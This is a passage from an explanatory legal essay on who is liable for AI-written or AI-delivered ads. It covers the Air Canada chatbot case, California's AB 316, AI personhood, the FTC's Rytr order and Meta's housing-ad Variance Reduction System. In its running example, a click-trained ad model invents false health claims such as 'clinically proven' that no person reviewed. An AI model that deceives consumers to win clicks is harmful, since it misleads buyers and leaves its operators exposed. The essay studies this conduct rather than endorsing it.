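Agency law, which determines when one person answers for what another does, leads to the same result. In the Restatement (Third) of Agency, its summary of American common law on the subject, the American Law Institute took the view that a computer program can neither represent anybody nor appoint a representative, and is an instrument of whoever uses it. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, compares such a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability because an employee was off on a "frolic" of their own, but DeMott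 explains that a company can't use this defence for its software, even if the software malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected.

The Restatement's drafters left a little room for a different rule, because they described programs as instruments only "at present". Powell argues in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the drafters had simple automated programs in mind, and that the law should grant personhood to systems that can handle unforeseen situations. But the rule rests on a program's inability to hold rights and owe duties, and an ad model doesn't gain that ability by writing sentences that nobody foresaw.

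Air Canada came close to testing whether a chatbot itself can be liable. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. But it also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

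In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024), a member of British Columbia's small claims tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The link to the correct policy did not relieve the airline of liability, much as Superdry could not rely on its product pages to explain "sustainable".

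The case is a weak test of whether software itself can be liable. The phrase "separate legal entity", which news reports have attributed to Air Canada, was Rivers's interpretation of a defence that the airline never explained. The decision does not bind other courts. Moffatt won by proving negligence, so the case does not show that a company is strictly liable for whatever its chatbot tells people. It is also uncertain how the decision applies to ads, since a Facebook ad appears on Meta's website under the seller's name. If every company were responsible for everything on its site, Meta would be liable for every ad it shows, which Rivers had no reason to consider.

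### The defence that California removed

California bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. The rule, Assembly Bill 316, is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, which would include the model maker, the platform and the advertiser.

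Defendants keep their other defences. They can dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an automated system. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available.

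If a Californian customer sued over the capsules, the seller could not blame the model, but it could blame Meta for training the model badly. Meta could reply that the seller should have read the ad. The customer would still have to prove a recognised wrong, such as negligence or false advertising, because the statute creates no new claim. Meta could probably still deny that it knew about the ad, since that is different from arguing that its software acted alone. A state law also can't take away Section 230 protection.

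The statute may therefore change the outcome of few cases. *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis for senators, found no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully and cited only Moffatt as an attempt. The bill's supporters wanted to settle the question before companies spent years testing it in court.

### The case for making AI a legal person

Legislatures could make an AI system a legal person, as they did with companies. The Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, raised this possibility in a 2025 discussion paper without recommending it. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Commission's concern about "liability gaps", in which an AI system causes harm and no person is liable. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how a gap could arise. The injured party can't sue the AI, and the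 owner argues that it neither controlled nor foresaw the AI's decision, so the owner keeps the benefits while others bear the risk.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of legal entity for AI agents, called an A-corp. An A-corp could not escape liability by arguing that one of its AI subagents had exceeded its authority. Its human owners would have limited liability by default, as shareholders do, so creditors could not normally reach the owners' personal assets.

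Critics object to that protection for owners. Chesterman (2026) writes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. An ad platform could do the same. Suppose it put its ad model into a separate entity with $20,000 in assets, and the model's false claims cost customers $200,000. If the customers could sue only that entity, they would recover at most 10% of their losses, and the platform would keep its ad revenue.

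Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) acknowledges, but it would require substantially restructuring existing law. Chesterman prefers strict duties of oversight and a requirement that companies set money aside for possible harm. A legislature could impose both on existing companies.

The argument about liability gaps is weak for advertising because someone is nearly always responsible for an ad. An advertiser is strictly liable to the FTC, and the Advertising Standards Authority held Golden Vape responsible for an ad it had never seen. Customers may still struggle to get their money back, but making an AI system a legal person wouldn't help them if it had no assets. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the commission also considered whether personality could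 give AI systems incentives. Baidu has already changed its ad model's behavior without legal personality, by changing the model's reward.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, published a non-binding legal statement concluding that existing English law can largely deal with harm caused by AI. Freshfields explains that the statement started from the premise that AI has no legal personality, so the law must allocate responsibility among people and companies. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce thought that developers of general-purpose models would not usually be liable for downstream harm they could not have foreseen.

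### The FTC's case against Rytr

The harm was easier to foresee in Rytr's case because one of its tools wrote customer reviews. Rytr sold a writing service with 43 templates for texts such as emails, blogs and story plots, and earned $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023. To generate a review, the user chose a tone and entered a few words. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, describes a user entering only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool produced a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

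Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, more than 1,200 a day. Another signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. The consumer group Truth in Advertising supported the FTC's case and stressed in its *Comment to FTC re Rytr proposed order* (2024) that users didn't have to enter anything about their own experience of a product.

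The FTC relied mainly on a theory called "means and instrumentalities" in its case against Rytr. Under this theory, a company breaks Section 5 of the FTC Act by giving others the means to deceive the public. The FTC did not accuse Rytr of deceiving consumers directly. The theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The retailers knew the labels were false, so the company argued that it had deceived nobody. The Court held it responsible because it had given the retailers what they needed to deceive their customers. The FTC also alleged that offering Rytr's review tool was an unfair practice. To be unfair, a practice must involve substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

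The commissioners voted 3–2 for the complaint on 25 September 2024, with the three Democrats in favour and the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, against. Rytr settled, and a final order of 16 December banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. No court examined the theory. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected to using settlements to advance claims that a court would very probably reject.

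An obvious weakness in the complaint was that the FTC did not identify a single published review generated by Rytr. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* notes that the FTC normally pairs a means and instrumentalities claim with an allegation that somebody actually deceived consumers.

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that under this theory, companies that sell pencils, word processors or online advertising space would be breaking the law, since people can use all of these to deceive. A consumer could use Rytr's tool to write a first draft and then correct it. When a product has both honest and dishonest uses, Ferguson wrote, the seller should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. He cited LeadClick as one of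 several cases that require knowledge. He also thought the complaint threatened free speech because it punished a company for a product that helps people write.

Ferguson later became chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside. Under Donald Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency was to review its past orders and seek to change or withdraw those that "unduly burden AI innovation". In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC's only two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. They reasoned that an order that corrected no violation did nothing for consumers, so any burden it placed on innovation was undue. Rytr had accepted the original ban and also consented to its removal.

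The two commissioners did not reject means and instrumentalities as a theory. They listed at least three situations in which it can apply:

- a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and the sellers use it on consumers;
- the product or service is inherently deceptive;
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.

The commissioners were right that the complaint lacked evidence of a published review. Their argument about what Rytr knew is less convincing. They wrote that the FTC had never alleged that Rytr knew or should have known what its subscribers did with the reviews. But it is hard to think of an honest reason to generate 1,200 reviews of replica goods a day, and Rytr had the records. A narrower case about Rytr's heaviest users might have succeeded, particularly if investigators had found some of the reviews online,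 but it would not have justified banning the whole tool.

Since no court ruled on either order, a future commission could revive the theory. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* reports more reopened orders in 2025 than in any earlier year and warns that settled FTC cases are becoming a less reliable guide. For now the policy seems stable. In August, Holland & Knight (2026) described the FTC as acting against false statements about AI products but unwilling to broadly restrict tools just because somebody might misuse them.

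The FTC has used the means and instrumentalities theory again under Ferguson. In the "Active Listening" case against Cox Media Group, it alleged that two smaller firms had supplied Cox with marketing materials that misled Cox's customers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Those allegations fit the first situation on the list.

### General tools, deceptive tools and a platform's own model

The maker of a general writing tool faces the least legal risk. If the capsule seller asks a chatbot for an ad and pastes the answer into Google's form, the chatbot's maker has sold a product with many honest uses and may never learn that the ad ran. The FTC didn't challenge Rytr's own template for Google search ads, even in 2024.

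A company that sells a tool for one deceptive purpose is hard to defend. Courts upheld FTC orders against makers of punch boards, which shops used for illegal lotteries. Ferguson wrote that he might have supported the Rytr complaint if the tool really had no legitimate use. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC in 2024, gave a more modern example, quoted by Lekas, of a developer who designed software to make deepfakes of tax officials and knew or should have known that scammers would use it. A generator marketed as a way to invent clinical trials for supplements would be just as hard to defend.

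Meta's ad generator has plenty of honest uses, so it isn't inherently deceptive. But Meta is much more involved than Rytr was. Rytr's users had to copy a review and post it elsewhere, and Rytr charged $29 a month for unlimited text whether or not anyone published it. A platform that runs its own model chooses the reward the model learns from, publishes the ads, records who saw them and earns money from showing them. The FTC could easily find a published example.

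The FTC's best argument against such a platform would be that the platform supplied deceptive marketing material. In 1963, an appeals court applied this reasoning to Regina, a company that gave retailers a deceptive list price, which they repeated to shoppers. A platform that gives the capsule seller the phrase "clinically proven" is in a similar position. In its 1999 Shell Oil decision, the FTC stated that a company that originates a misleading claim is liable if it passes the claim on with "knowledge or reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". That is a lower standard than LeadClick's, and a platform that trains its model on clicks may well meet it.

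The 2025 order offers the platform a possible defense. The original complaint alleged that Rytr's service had "created false and deceptive written content". Ferguson and Meador nevertheless found no allegation that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material, only that its customers might have used the tool to do so. If the customer is the author of whatever a tool writes, then the capsule seller wrote "clinically proven" and the platform supplied nothing. In Bouck, by contrast, Judge Seeborg treated generated words as Meta's creation. The FTC's view is reasonable when someone asks Rytr for a glowing review and gets one. It is much harder to accept when the seller didn't ask for such a claim and the platform showed it to the public without the seller reading it.

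The Taskforce's views on defamation support the same conclusion. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the Taskforce suggested that a business could count as the publisher of a model's output if it deployed the model to make public statements. An outside firm that only licensed a general model to the platform would have a better defence, unless it had also trained the model to win clicks.

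### Why product liability seldom helps

Product liability makes the producer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes without proof of carelessness, so it might avoid these arguments about knowledge and authorship. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, and so AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, such as the $30 a customer spent on capsules that did nothing.

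A customer whom the ad made ill has suffered a kind of harm the directive covers, but must still show that a product was defective. According to the directive's introductory text, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the older directive on an Austrian newspaper's tip to treat rheumatic pain with grated horseradish. The newspaper told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

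A platform would compare its ad to that newspaper. The customer could reply that the defective product was the model, which is software, rather than the sentence it wrote. No court appears to have decided which argument is right. Suing over the capsules would not be much easier. When courts decide how safe people could expect a product to be, they consider how its producer presented it, but an ad that exaggerates what harmless capsules can do doesn't make them dangerous.

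The new directive does not bind the United Kingdom, and CMS's *UKJT consultation* indicates that software such as chatbots remains outside the UK's product liability statute for now. American courts also generally refuse product liability claims for purely financial loss. In England, a misled customer could sue for negligent misrepresentation, the claim Moffatt won in Canada. CMS expects such cases to depend on whether a person or company had assumed responsibility for the information and whether relying on it was reasonable. The customer could more easily prove both against the seller, whose name is on the ad, than against a platform or model maker they may never have heard of.

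## Housing ads on Facebook: the settlements and the changed delivery system

Unlike a customer misled by an ad, someone harmed by discriminatory advertising may never learn that the ad exists, because the platform showed it to other people. In the United States, the main legal fight over this kind of harm concerned housing ads on Facebook. Civil rights groups, and later the federal government, accused the company (renamed Meta in 2021) of helping landlords exclude people and of using its own software to skew who saw the ads. Both disputes ended in settlements, so no court decided whether Meta had broken the law.

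### What the Fair Housing Act forbids

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans housing discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin or familial status, which mainly means having children under 18. It doesn't cover age. Nobody may refuse to sell or rent a home, or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of a protected trait.

A separate clause forbids publishing a housing ad that "indicates any preference, limitation, or discrimination" based on a protected trait, or causing someone else to publish one. It can therefore apply both to a landlord and to the newspaper or website that carries the ad. Courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand the ad, so a plaintiff does not have to prove intent.

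In 2015 the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. It added that plaintiffs can't rely on a statistical gap alone and must identify a policy that causes it.

These rules are easier to apply to an ad's words than to its audience. If a platform shows a neutrally worded ad for a flat only to men, nothing in the ad indicates a preference. Regulations from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) partly fill this gap by forbidding advertisers to choose media or locations that deny some people information about housing because of a protected trait. A landlord who excludes mothers from an online audience does much the same thing. The comparison is weaker for ad delivery, because the platform's optimiser picks people it predicts will click, although it may use sex or race to make that prediction.

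### The 2019 settlement and the federal charge

In 2016 journalists showed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity", a category the company inferred from their behaviour. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an association of civil rights groups, and some of its members sued Facebook in New York in March 2018. A year later Facebook settled this case and several others about housing, job and credit ads, paying just under $5 million in total.

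It also agreed to remove many of advertisers' targeting options. They could no longer target housing, job or credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code, according to the Associated Press's *US charges Facebook with high-tech housing discrimination* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that Facebook would also stop considering those categories when it built "lookalike" audiences, groups of people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. Facebook would let anyone search its housing ads, including those aimed at other people, so fair housing groups could find ads their staff would not otherwise have seen.

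On 28 March 2019, nine days after the announcement, HUD formally charged Facebook with housing discrimination. Such a charge means HUD has found reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law, but it is not a judgment. Advertisers had been able to exclude people whom Facebook classified as parents, born outside America, non-Christian or interested in accessibility, according to Hudson Valley Press' *HUD Charges Facebook With Housing Discrimination* (2019).

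The ACLU (2019), a civil liberties group that took part in the settlement, pointed out that the agreement would address many of these practices. But HUD had also objected to the software that determines who receives an ad. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in the settled cases, told RISMedia that this delivery algorithm was the most important issue those settlements "did not reform". Facebook said it had wanted to find a solution, but that HUD had insisted on getting sensitive user data without adequate safeguards.

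### Skewed delivery with neutral targeting

The month after HUD's charge, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues published evidence about ad delivery in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They bought Facebook ads, targeted competing ads at the same audience, and compared who saw each one. The advertiser's targeting could not explain any difference in who saw the ads.

An ad's budget affected the share of men in its audience even when nothing else changed. With a very low budget, the audience was over 55% men, and with a high budget the share fell below 45%. Other advertisers often compete harder to reach women, which makes it more expensive to show ads to them, so a low-budget ad's audience has a higher share of men.

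The content of the ad had a much larger effect. Ads about bodybuilding could reach audiences that were over 80% men, and ads for cosmetics over 90% women. To separate Facebook's predictions from users' reactions, the researchers made some pictures almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. The audiences were still skewed, which is strong evidence that Facebook's systems had classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested in them.

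Facebook does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad. The researchers therefore took names from North Carolina's voter records, which list race, and built audiences with Black voters from some regions and white voters from others. They could then infer viewers' probable race from Facebook's report of where people saw the ad. They reversed the regions in a second run, which helped rule out local differences. With identical targeting, some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black. The ads differed in whether the home was for rent or sale and in how expensive it seemed.

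The researchers had written these ads themselves, so the range doesn't measure how skewed real landlords' ads were. But Ali and colleagues showed that a landlord could choose an inclusive audience and still not reach it, so no one could assume that the 2019 settlement, which dealt with targeting, had solved the problem.

### United States v. Meta

Facebook chose to have a federal court decide HUD's charge, which required the Justice Department to sue. The two sides first negotiated for more than three years. On 21 June 2022 the department filed both its complaint and a settlement, and a federal court in New York approved the settlement on 27 June.

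According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022), the complaint alleged that, until at least 2019, Meta let advertisers include or exclude people by categories related to protected traits. It also alleged that Meta's lookalike tool built audiences partly from those traits, as did Special Ad Audiences, the version that replaced it for housing ads in 2019. Finally, it alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms used protected traits to predict who would respond to an ad and to decide who saw it.

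Lookalike targeting could allegedly reproduce the racial makeup of the list an advertiser uploaded. For example, if a landlord uploads a list of tenants who are nearly all white, the tool looks for similar people and may find mostly white people, even if the landlord never mentions race and the tool has no field for it. An audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues found that demographic bias persisted in Special Ad Audiences after the 2019 changes.

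The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Meta was liable for disparate treatment because it intentionally classified users by protected traits and designed algorithms that relied on those traits. It also alleged disparate impact because the algorithms affected users differently according to the groups they belonged to. The distinction became important after 2025, when the government turned against disparate impact claims but not disparate treatment claims.

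Meta denied wrongdoing and disputed that the Fair Housing Act applied to its conduct. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it admitted nothing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed. Meta took in that much roughly every 31 seconds in 2022, when its revenue was about $117 billion, so the changes to its systems were the only substantial part of the settlement. Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022, keep the targeting limits from 2019, and build a system that would bring the audience that sees a housing ad closer to the audience eligible to see it.

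The Justice Department alleged that skewed delivery violates the Act, and the judge approved the settlement without deciding any issue of fact or law about liability. Courts in New York review such agreements deferentially, asking whether they are fair and reasonable and whether they harm the public interest. The case put Meta's ad targeting and delivery under court oversight for the first time, but it set no precedent that skewed delivery is illegal. Some later accounts overstate what happened. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), for example, says the department found that skewed delivery violates the Act.

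### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta named its new system the Variance Reduction System (VRS), where "variance" means the gap between two audiences, not statistical variance. Meta's engineers explain the design in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023).

The process starts when an advertiser declares that an ad concerns housing. Meta also looks for undeclared housing ads and refuses to run them. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad on Meta's services in the past 30 days. Meta weights each person by the number of ads they saw in that period. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are eligible, but the women saw 40 ads each and the men 20. Women then make up two-thirds of the weighted audience, and an ad that goes to women two-thirds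 of the time counts as perfectly balanced.

Meta measures sex from what people state in their profiles. It doesn't ask Americans for their race, so it estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method combines census data on how common each surname is among racial groups with data on the racial makeup of each ZIP code. The result is a set of probabilities, for example that a person with a given surname and ZIP code is 70% likely to be Hispanic. Meta totals these probabilities for batches of people and adds random noise to the totals, which makes it harder to infer anything about an individual. The system uses four racial groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

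Once the ad is running, the system compares the people who see it with the eligible audience. Imagine a landlord whose eligible audience, weighted as above, is half women. After 1,000 impressions (an impression is one showing of the ad to one person), 700 have gone to women and 300 to men. The formula is

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of women − actual share of women| + |eligible share of men − actual share of men|)

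which gives ½ × (|0.5 − 0.7| + |0.5 − 0.3|) = 0.2, or 20%. In other words, 200 of the 1,000 impressions would have had to go to men instead of women for the two audiences to match.

The system corrects the gap through the auction. Each time the ad could be shown, two models, one for sex and one for race, vote on whether to raise the bid. They receive a numerical summary of the user's activity and data on which groups have received too few impressions so far, but not the user's own sex or race. A tie counts as a no. If the result is yes, the system multiplies the advertiser's bid by a fixed number large enough to have won about 40% of similar past auctions. Meta also tested a version that lowered the bid when the result was no.

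Suppose the landlord's ad has the same values in the auction as the capsule ad had: 12 cents for a woman and 4 cents for a man, against 8 cents for a rival ad. Without any correction, only the woman sees it. If the system multiplies the bid by 2.5 for users whose activity resembles the man's, the ad becomes worth 10 cents and wins. If it halves the bid for users like the woman, the ad becomes worth 6 cents and loses. (The multipliers are invented.)

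A later correction must also make up for earlier skew. If the landlord's ad will have 3,000 impressions in total, the final gap will be no more than 10% only if women receive at most 1,800 of them. They have already received 700 of the first 1,000, so they can receive at most 1,100 of the remaining 2,000, or 55%. To remove the gap, the system would have to give women 40% of the remaining impressions.

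Keeping sex and race out of the model protects privacy, but the correction only works if a user's activity indicates their sex or race reasonably well. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* similarly argues that a successful system has the same effect as one that uses those traits directly. Meta therefore settled a lawsuit about algorithms that relied on protected traits by building one that must, in effect, infer them. Inferring them seems justified when the purpose is to undo a skew that Meta's own software introduced, but a court hostile to any use of race might disagree.

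In a two-week test, Timmaraju and colleagues compared two versions of the system with ordinary delivery. The version that could both raise and lower bids cut the share of ads with a gap above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The version that could only raise bids cut it by 54% for sex and 30% for race. All four reductions were smaller than predicted in simulations.

### The targets and the reviewer's results

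The 2022 agreement did not specify how small the gaps had to be. In January 2023 the parties agreed on targets that became stricter over the year. The targets set minimum "coverage", the share of housing ads whose gap stays within 10% or 5%. For ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the final targets required 91.7% of ads to be within 10% for sex and 81.0% for race, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Almost one in five of these ads could therefore have a racial gap above 10% without breaching the agreement.

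Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked Meta's results every four months. The table gives its findings for the first period, which ended in April 2023, and for a later period under the final targets. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different groups of ads.

| Gap allowed | First target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | First result | Final target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Later result |
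|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 78.3% | 83.8% |
| Race, up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Race, up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 58.8% |

Meta met every target, but only narrowly for race. Even in the later period, about 41% of the ads had a racial gap of more than 5%.

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly in both periods, but the firm calculated them from totals that Meta had given it, so the match is weaker confirmation than it may seem. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse did not run test ads, so it could do little to check whether Meta had counted the impressions correctly. It did use synthetic data to examine how sampling, noise and the race estimates could affect the results. It could also ask Meta for more information, and a judge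 would settle any dispute. Its reports are good evidence that Meta calculated the agreed measures correctly, but they can't show whether more people saw housing ads.

### What the outside audit found

The best independent evidence comes from *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which examines both the terms of the settlement and the delivery system.

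Their main objection to the terms is that the targets count impressions, not people. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the measured gap is zero, although 100 times as many men as women saw the ad. The researchers recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

The targets also count every ad above the minimum size equally, however many impressions it gets, so Meta could in theory meet a target by correcting only small campaigns. To estimate how much this might matter, Imana and colleagues used public data on nearly 33,000 political ads. If the 81% target for race applied to these ads, Meta could leave out the largest 19%, which accounted for about 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but Guidehouse could easily have checked by comparing the size of the ads that met the threshold with the size of those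 that didn't.

The researchers ran 36 pairs of ads. The two ads in each pair had the same picture and similar audiences, and each ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20. The researchers declared one ad in each pair as housing, which turns the VRS on, and didn't declare the other. They used ads for hair products, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because leaving a real housing ad undeclared would break Meta's rules.

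The system clearly reduced the racial gap, which exceeded 10% without it in all 18 pairs that tested race. With the system, the gap was below 10% in all 18 pairs and below 5% in 15. The system had little effect on the gap by sex because most of those ads were already within 5%. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads. This makes the corrected ads look somewhat closer to the baseline than they may have been, but it probably doesn't explain the result for race because the uncorrected ads were so much further away.

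Ads with the VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. A landlord who would have reached 1,000 people could therefore expect to reach about 900 for the same money. Meta doesn't tell advertisers how the system has changed their costs. In four of six comparisons with the hair product ad, both groups saw the ad less than before. Lawyers and philosophers call this levelling down, because the disadvantaged group gains nothing. These figures come from small, cheap campaigns for other products, so the effect on a typical housing ad may be different.

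Meta could presumably reduce the cost. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that divides an ad's budget between demographic groups, and it reached more people in every group at a lower price than the VRS did. But the researchers knew people's race from voter records. Meta would have to assign people to racial groups before showing them ads, which is legally riskier than correcting delivery based on aggregate measurements.

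Meta had volunteered to extend the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers declared the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, much closer to the 60–65% for the uncorrected ad than to the 43–44% when it was declared as a housing ad. The comparison used only one advertisement, but it suggests that the system changed the audience more where a court could enforce targets.

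Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the VRS does not address disability, national origin or combinations of traits. The Fair Housing Act protects seven traits, and the VRS measures only two of them, sex and race. Because it measures these separately, an ad could match its eligible audience on both and still be shown to very few Black women.

Correcting delivery also cannot offset the landlord's choice of area, because the system compares an ad's viewers only with the people eligible to see it. If 90% of the eligible people in that area are white, an ad whose viewers are 90% white has no racial gap by this standard.

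### When court oversight ended

The settlement had a four-year term that ended on 27 June 2026, and the court kept its authority over the case only for that period. The parties could have asked to amend the agreement or end it early, but neither party appears to have announced either change. By its terms, the agreement has therefore expired and no longer requires Meta to run the VRS, meet the targets or pay for a reviewer.

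Meta does not appear to have announced whether it would keep or remove the VRS after June, so whether the system still runs is unknown. The public record of its performance stopped earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024, with an update that December. Under the four-month schedule, five more reporting periods ended before the settlement did.

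Meta has some reason to keep the changed delivery system. It is already built, and removing it could help a plaintiff argue that Meta knew of a less discriminatory way to deliver ads and abandoned it. But the system also makes ads more expensive, and Meta must keep adapting it to new ad-ranking models.

Meta gives housing advertisers limited or no access to targeting options such as age, gender, ZIP code and lookalike audiences, according to a version of a Meta help page saved by ConductAtlas, which keeps copies of companies' terms and policies. The limits also apply in Canada and some European countries, where the American settlement had no force, so Meta evidently had other reasons for adopting them. They restrict what a landlord can select, but they don't show how Meta's software chooses among the people who remain.

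Outsiders could investigate by repeating Imana and colleagues' experiment, which would cost $1,440 in advertising for all 36 pairs. If ads declared as housing had the same skew as undeclared ones, that would be strong evidence that Meta had turned the system off or weakened it.

When the settlement ended, Meta also lost the government's promise not to sue over the kinds of practices the settlement covered. The government gave up its claims from before June 2022, but it can now sue over later conduct, subject to the usual time limits, though a federal case based on disparate impact is very unlikely under the present administration.

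### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. He also told them to review existing court settlements and injunctions that relied on disparate impact. The order presents the theory as pressuring businesses to consider race in order to achieve racial balance. Supporters reply that it covers unjustified barriers even when nobody can prove a discriminatory motive.

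The VRS illustrates both arguments. Critics object to how it works, which is by bringing the proportions of each group closer to a target. But an optimiser has no motive that a plaintiff could prove, so disparate impact may be the only practical way to challenge its results.

Several agencies followed the order:

- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about job discrimination, moved in September 2025 to close its pending disparate impact charges.
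- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to exclude disparate impact from its rules on fair lending.
- The Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025.
- HUD proposed in January 2026 to delete its regulation on disparate impact in housing and leave the subject to the courts.

None of these steps changes a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and only Congress can remove it. In housing, the theory depends on the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. That ruling binds every lower court whether or not HUD has a regulation, but a more conservative Supreme Court could overturn it. The theory is least secure in lending, where the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

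The retreat also doesn't affect disparate treatment claims. The Justice Department alleged in 2022 that Meta's algorithms used protected traits as inputs, and a future complaint could repeat the allegation without mentioning disparate impact. Proving it would require access to the models, and would be harder if Meta removed all such inputs and the software relied on proxies instead.

Private plaintiffs can still bring both kinds of claim under the Fair Housing Act. They have two years to sue and can seek compensation, punitive damages, an injunction and their legal fees. But they often struggle to show that an ad they never saw harmed them personally. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Virginia rejected a suit by Neuhtah Opiotennione, a woman in her fifties who alleged that apartment managers had aimed Facebook ads at younger people. The court held that she had not shown a concrete injury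 of her own. She had sued under local age discrimination laws, but plaintiffs must show a personal injury in every federal suit.

Plaintiffs have a better chance if they can compare what two people saw. In Vargas v. Facebook (2023), Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother, alleged that Facebook showed her fewer housing ads than it showed a white friend who ran the same search. The Ninth Circuit allowed her case to continue and held that Section 230 did not protect Facebook at that stage, because its own targeting tools had allegedly contributed to the discrimination. The decision was unpublished, so it has little force as precedent. The case differs from Bouck and Suddeth because the choice of who sees an ad can itself be the unlawful act in a discrimination suit, whereas it is separate from what makes the ad unlawful in a suit about a false claim.

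States can enforce their own laws without federal cooperation. In 2018, before any of the federal settlements, Washington's attorney general obtained a binding promise from Facebook to stop letting advertisers exclude people from housing and other ads by race, religion and similar traits. Facebook paid $90,000 and applied the change nationally. California's housing law expressly covers practices with a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. Trump's order told the attorney general to look for grounds on which federal law might override such state rules. That would be difficult in housing because the Fair Housing Act expressly preserves state laws that protect the same rights.

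A state attorney general could also use an investigation to demand the records that private plaintiffs lack and find out whether Meta still runs the VRS. The attorney general could make a new version of the system a condition of any settlement.

### When the landlord is liable too

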